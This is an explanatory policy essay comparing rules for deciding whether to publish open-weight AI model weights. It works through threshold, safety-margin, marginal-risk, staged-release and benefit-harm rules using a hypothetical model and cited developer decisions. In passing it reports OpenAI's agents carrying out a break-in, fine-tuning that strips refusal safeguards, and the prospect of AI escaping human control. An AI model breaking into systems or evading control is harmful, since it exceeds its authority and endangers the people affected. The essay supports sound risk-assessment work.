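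## Rules for turning the results into a release decision

After testing its model and disclosing the results, a developer needs a rule for deciding whether to publish the weights. The same model can pass one reasonable rule and fail another.

A hypothetical chat model scores 12% on a set of agent tasks as shipped. After its developer fine-tunes it at the assumed attacker budget B, it scores 31%. The developer forecasts 42% at ten times that budget, give or take 8 points, and has decided that an open-weight model scoring 45% would be too dangerous to release. The best open-weight rival scores 28% as shipped and 36% after the same fine-tuning.

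| Rule | Scores compared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the shipped score | 12% against the 45% threshold | Release |
| Judge the ceiling at budget B | 31% against the 45% threshold | Release |
| Add a safety margin | 50%, the top of the forecast, against the 45% threshold | Withhold |
| Judge what the release adds, with the rival as shipped | 31% against 28% | Withhold |
| Judge what the release adds, with the rival fine-tuned | 31% against 36% | Release |

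A developer can also release the model in stages, or weigh the expected benefits of release against the expected harm.

### A fixed threshold

Judging the shipped score takes few resources, and the result describes the version most people will run. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of recent open-weight models estimated harm similarly, by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. But the rule doesn't account for anything outsiders can do to the weights, and a developer can satisfy it with superficial changes. Training the invented model to stop after each step and ask for permission might lower its score from 12% to 3%, but an outsider could still raise it to 31%.

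The ceiling rule uses the fine-tuned score instead. A developer can set the threshold before testing, and nothing a rival does can change the decision. The main objection is that the fine-tuned score of 31% is only a lower bound on the ceiling, so a developer that fine-tunes its model badly is more likely to pass.

The threshold is also a matter of judgement, and outsiders can't assess it if the developer keeps it private, as OpenAI did with the gpt-oss thresholds that METR (2025) asked about. Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be lower for open weights than for closed models, because the developer can't control who uses an open model or how. In their framework, the right level depends on how much harm society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to release now could become acceptable once hospitals and software companies have better defences.

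### A safety margin

Under the margin rule, the top of the forecast range has to stay below the threshold, which is 45% here. The margin covers both an outsider with ten times the assumed budget and an error in the forecast. The hypothetical model fails because its forecast at the larger budget is 42%, and adding 8 points for forecast error brings it to 50%. The larger budget alone would not have made it fail, since 42% is below the threshold.

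A developer applying this rule should state what share of outcomes the range covers. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the range covers 95% of outcomes, the model has a 23% chance of reaching 45% at the larger budget. If the range covers only 68%, the chance is 35%. A developer willing to accept a 25% chance would release the model in the first case and withhold it in the second.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a margin, especially for open-weight models, partly because evaluators have limited means of bringing out a model's capabilities. It suggests, for example, setting the threshold halfway to the level of human experts. If experts scored 60% on the agent tasks, the threshold would be 30%, and the invented model's measured score of 31% would be enough to fail it without a forecast.

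The main objection is that safety margins accumulate. A developer might assume a generous attacker budget, set the threshold well below the capability level it considers dangerous, and judge the model by the top of the forecast range. That would allow for much the same uncertainty three times, and the developer could end up withholding a useful model that almost nobody could misuse.

The rule also favours developers that can afford more training runs. If further runs narrowed the range to 2 points either way, the top of the range would be 44% and the invented model would pass. This gives developers a good reason to improve their forecasts, but also a reason to report a range that is too narrow. Reviewers could guard against that by checking how accurate the developer's earlier forecasts were.

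Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose making openness depend on "demonstrated safety", with credible evidence that the developer can effectively mitigate the risks. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If Krueger is right, strictly requiring proof of safety would block every capable open-weight model. A workable rule has to state how much remaining risk is acceptable, which makes it a margin rule.

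### What the release adds

The three rules above judge absolute risk, the total risk that a model's abilities pose. Other rules judge only marginal risk, the part that the release itself adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made an influential case for looking at marginal risk. Some researchers had warned that open models could provide accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for analysing a threat:

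1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Their own analysis of two threats shows that the method doesn't always favour openness. They judged the marginal risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, because people could easily customise open image models for this purpose and run them on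 a phone, and the available defences were weak.

When Kapoor and colleagues reached their finding on software flaws in February 2024, they assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, which puts that assumption in doubt. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated the assumption, readers can see which part of the analysis needs revising.

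The best argument for a marginal rule is that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equivalent. But equivalence is hard to measure. After fine-tuning, the invented model scores 3 points more than its rival as shipped, but 5 points less than the rival after fine-tuning. Comparing the two fine-tuned versions is fairer, since an outsider can train either model.

Few developers have the staff or time to fine-tune every rival, but a developer can compare its fine-tuned model with untuned rivals. This exaggerates what the new model adds, so the developer can rely on the comparison if its model passes. If the model fails, as the invented one does, fine-tuning the best rival is worthwhile. The comparison also holds only for the budget tested. The new model's forecast at ten times that budget is 42%, and the developer would need to make the same forecast for the rival.

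Özcan and colleagues point out the more serious problem that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Under a purely marginal rule, that model becomes the baseline for everyone else, so the least cautious developer in effect sets the standard.

Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their framework as a complete rule for release decisions. They acknowledged that it does not weigh benefits against risks, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover unforeseen threats.

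### The ratchet

A strict marginal rule would block any model that beat the best one available, which would end progress in open-weight models. A more tolerant rule might allow a model to score up to 5 points above the best one available. The invented model would then pass against either version of its rival. But suppose that five developers in turn each release a model that scores 4 points more than the last, starting from the rival's 28%, and that fine-tuning adds 8 points to each model, as it does to the rival.

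| Release | Score as shipped | Points added | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rival | 28% | – | 36% |
| First | 32% | 4 | 40% |
| Second | 36% | 4 | 44% |
| Third | 40% | 4 | 48% |
| Fourth | 44% | 4 | 52% |
| Fifth | 48% | 4 | 56% |

The tolerant rule blocks none of these releases, although the last model scores above 45% as shipped. The third release is the first to pass 45% after fine-tuning. Each developer could accurately report that it had added only 4 points.

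Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach dangerous levels without any clear jump. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that companies or regulators have to set a stable level of tolerable risk before they can use marginal analysis.

Supporters of the marginal approach can reply that defences also improve over time. If defences improved enough to raise the tolerable level from 45% to 60%, all five releases would be acceptable, but someone would have to measure that improvement. Supporters can also point out that once a model above the threshold is available, withholding another at the same level prevents little harm. That is a fair objection to a rigid threshold, but it doesn't apply to the first model to cross it.

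It therefore makes sense to keep a fixed threshold and use marginal comparisons below it, for example to decide how much testing a model needs. In a similar proposal, Tse and colleagues use the closed frontier as the baseline and recommend the most intensive evaluation for open-weight models that exceed it and lighter measures for those well below it.

### How OpenAI and Thinking Machines decided

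OpenAI planned to release its open-weight model in July 2025 but postponed the release for more safety tests. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Aidan Clark similarly wrote that "this one can't be deprecated". OpenAI released the gpt-oss models on August 5.

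For absolute risk, OpenAI asked whether outsiders could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to the High level in biology or cybersecurity. For marginal risk, it asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It answered no to both. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without being fine-tuned itself.

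OpenAI therefore took a cautious shortcut and compared its own fine-tuned model with competitors' models that had not been fine-tuned. Wallace and colleagues still thought the release might slightly increase biological capability, so the company accepted that risk.

The absolute test was necessary because OpenAI was already treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If gpt-oss had been judged only by what it added to existing products, someone might have argued that it could safely be as capable in biology as ChatGPT Agent, even though OpenAI can't monitor or restrict published weights. Of the release decisions discussed here, this one had the best structure, but outsiders couldn't check the threshold, and the marginal comparison with open models covered only biology.

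Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling and Inkling-Small mainly on marginal risk, because neither model was at the frontier. It considered a finding of no new dangerous capability "important but not sufficient", so it also examined whether the models' accessibility, ease of customisation or ability to handle images and audio would make harmful capabilities easier to use. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

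One of Thinking Machines' reasons was that defenders were already dealing with models at or above Inkling's level. That would be true even if those models were already too dangerous, so relying on it does not prevent the ratchet. The company recognises that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, and plans to publish access criteria and stop conditions.

### Release in stages

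Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights because the risk is broadly acceptable even after likely modifications. In the yellow zone, it restricts or stages the release, and in the red zone it suspends the release. The invented model probably belongs in the yellow zone and is a candidate for staged release, because its measured score passes the threshold but its forecast range does not.

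Releasing a model in stages can supply evidence that tests can't. If the developer first offers fine-tuning on its own servers, it can see whether any customer gets the model well above 31%. Thinking Machines says that each stage should widen access only when the evidence supports it, and that the process need not end with publishing the weights.

A delay can also give defenders a head start. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a period in which selected defenders have the model before the public does. It helps only if they put protections in place before the weights come out and before capable adversaries get an equivalent model elsewhere. If both groups act at random times with constant average rates, the probability of a head start is

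μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)d))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protections, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and d is the length of the delay. Commey's baseline value for λ is 0.95 a year, so adversaries take about 13 months on average to find one. The table combines that value with three illustrative deployment times.

| Average time defenders need | Head start with a two-week delay | Head start with a three-month delay |
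|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 62% | 96% |
| One month | 36% | 89% |
| Three months | 14% | 57% |

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 over two weeks. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access, and finally published the weights. Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of staged release, though Z.ai employees helped write their framework. Axios reports that Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. The company said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

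If a typical software maintainer needs a month to fix such flaws, two weeks was probably too short. It was also too short for the most prominent outside assessments to influence the decision. CAISI, for example, published its findings about three weeks after the weights were due.

The release also looks hard to justify by a marginal rule. *GLM-5.3* reports 54.4% on ExploitBench for Z.ai's model and 32.2% for Kimi K3, a leading open-weight rival. Few marginal rules would allow a 22-point gain, so the case for release has to rest on the benefits.

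*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the temporary delay with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cyber work. It quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". But it also cites tests in which Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. Kimi K3's result offers little reassurance about GLM-5.3, which achieved arbitrary code execution on eight tasks in the Japanese institute's test.

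The main objection to staged release is that the stages can become a formality. A developer that announces a release date in advance commits itself before seeing the evidence, even if it can still change its mind. Thinking Machines concedes that it hasn't settled what evidence should justify each step. Limiting downloads to approved users may not work either. Kapoor and colleagues cite the March 2023 leak of Meta's first LLaMA model as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

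### Benefits, harms and the value of waiting

A developer that looks only at risk will undervalue openness. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open models support innovation and competition, and let more people decide how AI should behave. Open models also let researchers repeat an experiment on the same weights years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Thinking Machines notes that researchers needed direct access to open weights to discover how shallow refusal training is.

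Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because safeguards on leading US models stopped them from helping. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a disagreement over how far this example generalises. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. They could both be right, since Hugging Face has far more technical skill than most hospitals.

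Commey's model helps to separate these groups. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something equivalent. A state agency might steal weights or copy a hosted model's abilities by training on its answers, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software probably couldn't. If the model would be worth q to a group, and the group finds substitutes at rate λ, the expected amount that release adds by time t is

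q × e^(−λt)

With Commey's baseline rates, release adds 39% of q to sophisticated adversaries after one year and 50% to defenders, who find substitutes more slowly. Opportunistic attackers have few alternatives, so release gives them nearly all of q. Withholding a model may therefore hinder amateurs more than it hinders governments. In Commey's simulations, each of four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, was best under some assumptions. Commey's model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

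Because publication is irreversible, waiting can be better even when the expected benefits of immediate release exceed the expected harm. Suppose releasing the invented model now would bring 20 units of benefit, with a 23% chance of also causing 60 units of harm. The expected value is 20 − 0.23 × 60, or 6.2 units. Waiting six months would lose 4 units of benefit. But if tests during that time showed for certain whether the model was dangerous, the developer would release it only if it was safe, and the expected value of waiting would be 0.77 × 16, or 12.3 units.

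More generally, when the tests are conclusive, waiting is better if

p(H − b) > (1 − p)c

where p is the chance that release causes serious harm, H is the size of that harm, b is the benefit of releasing now, and c is the benefit lost through delay. If the developer learns nothing and defenders make no preparations, waiting is worth only 2.2 units in this example. A delay has to produce something to be worthwhile.

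One objection is that nobody can measure these quantities well. The result also depends on who does the calculation, because Commey assumes that a private laboratory counts its own profit but only part of the harm. If the developer in the example received all the benefit and bore a tenth of the harm, releasing now would be worth 18.6 units to it, more than it could gain by waiting. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask for a developer's estimates as well as its conclusion.

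### When a ban on agents limits general capability

Some regulators might want to allow open-weight tools but not open-weight agents. A ceiling rule could have the opposite effect. Suppose a model trained only to answer scientific questions scores 5% on agent tasks as shipped and 50% after fine-tuning, while a small agent scores 30% as shipped and 33% after fine-tuning. With a threshold of 45% on the fine-tuned score, the rule would block the question-answering model and permit the agent.

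Critics could reasonably say that such a rule in effect limits general capability. The ability to plan, code and follow complicated instructions makes a model useful as a tool and also easier to turn into an agent. Thinking Machines hopes to separate some dangerous capabilities from general intelligence by removing specialised knowledge from the training data. This seems promising for biology, where much of the danger depends on protocols and findings in particular documents. It is less promising for agency, because a developer would have to remove ordinary skills that people want in a tool.

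Still, the ceiling also depends on how much a model gains from fine-tuning. In the web results, the same training helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by very different amounts, even though the models are similar. These differences matter most at small budgets. With enough money, an outsider can make up for many of a model's weaknesses, so the ceiling depends more on general capability.

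Regulators could base the release rule on the cost of turning a tool into an agent. For example, they could allow a tool's weights to be published if turning it into an agent that scores 45% would cost at least $1 million. That would reward developers for designing tools that are hard to convert, although no existing method reliably prevents conversion.

A policy of allowing only tools is much easier to apply to hosted models, because the provider controls the scaffold, the fine-tuning and any external guard. Once the weights are public, other people can change all three, so "tool" describes only the version the developer released.

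Regulators who want the policy to cover open weights have to limit the models' capabilities or control the people who train agents from them. A capability limit could deprive a rural clinic of a good offline medical model because someone else could train it to run commands. Controlling the people who train agents would mean policing work they can do in private. Neither approach would remove agents such as GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

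The right choice depends partly on why regulators want to restrict agents. If they are worried about misuse, they can test models directly on dangerous tasks and allow capable ones that add little risk there. If they fear that AI systems will escape human control, general agentic skill is a more relevant measure, but limiting it will affect many useful models. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their analysis because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Regulators who disagree would need to explain why publishing the weights increases that danger.
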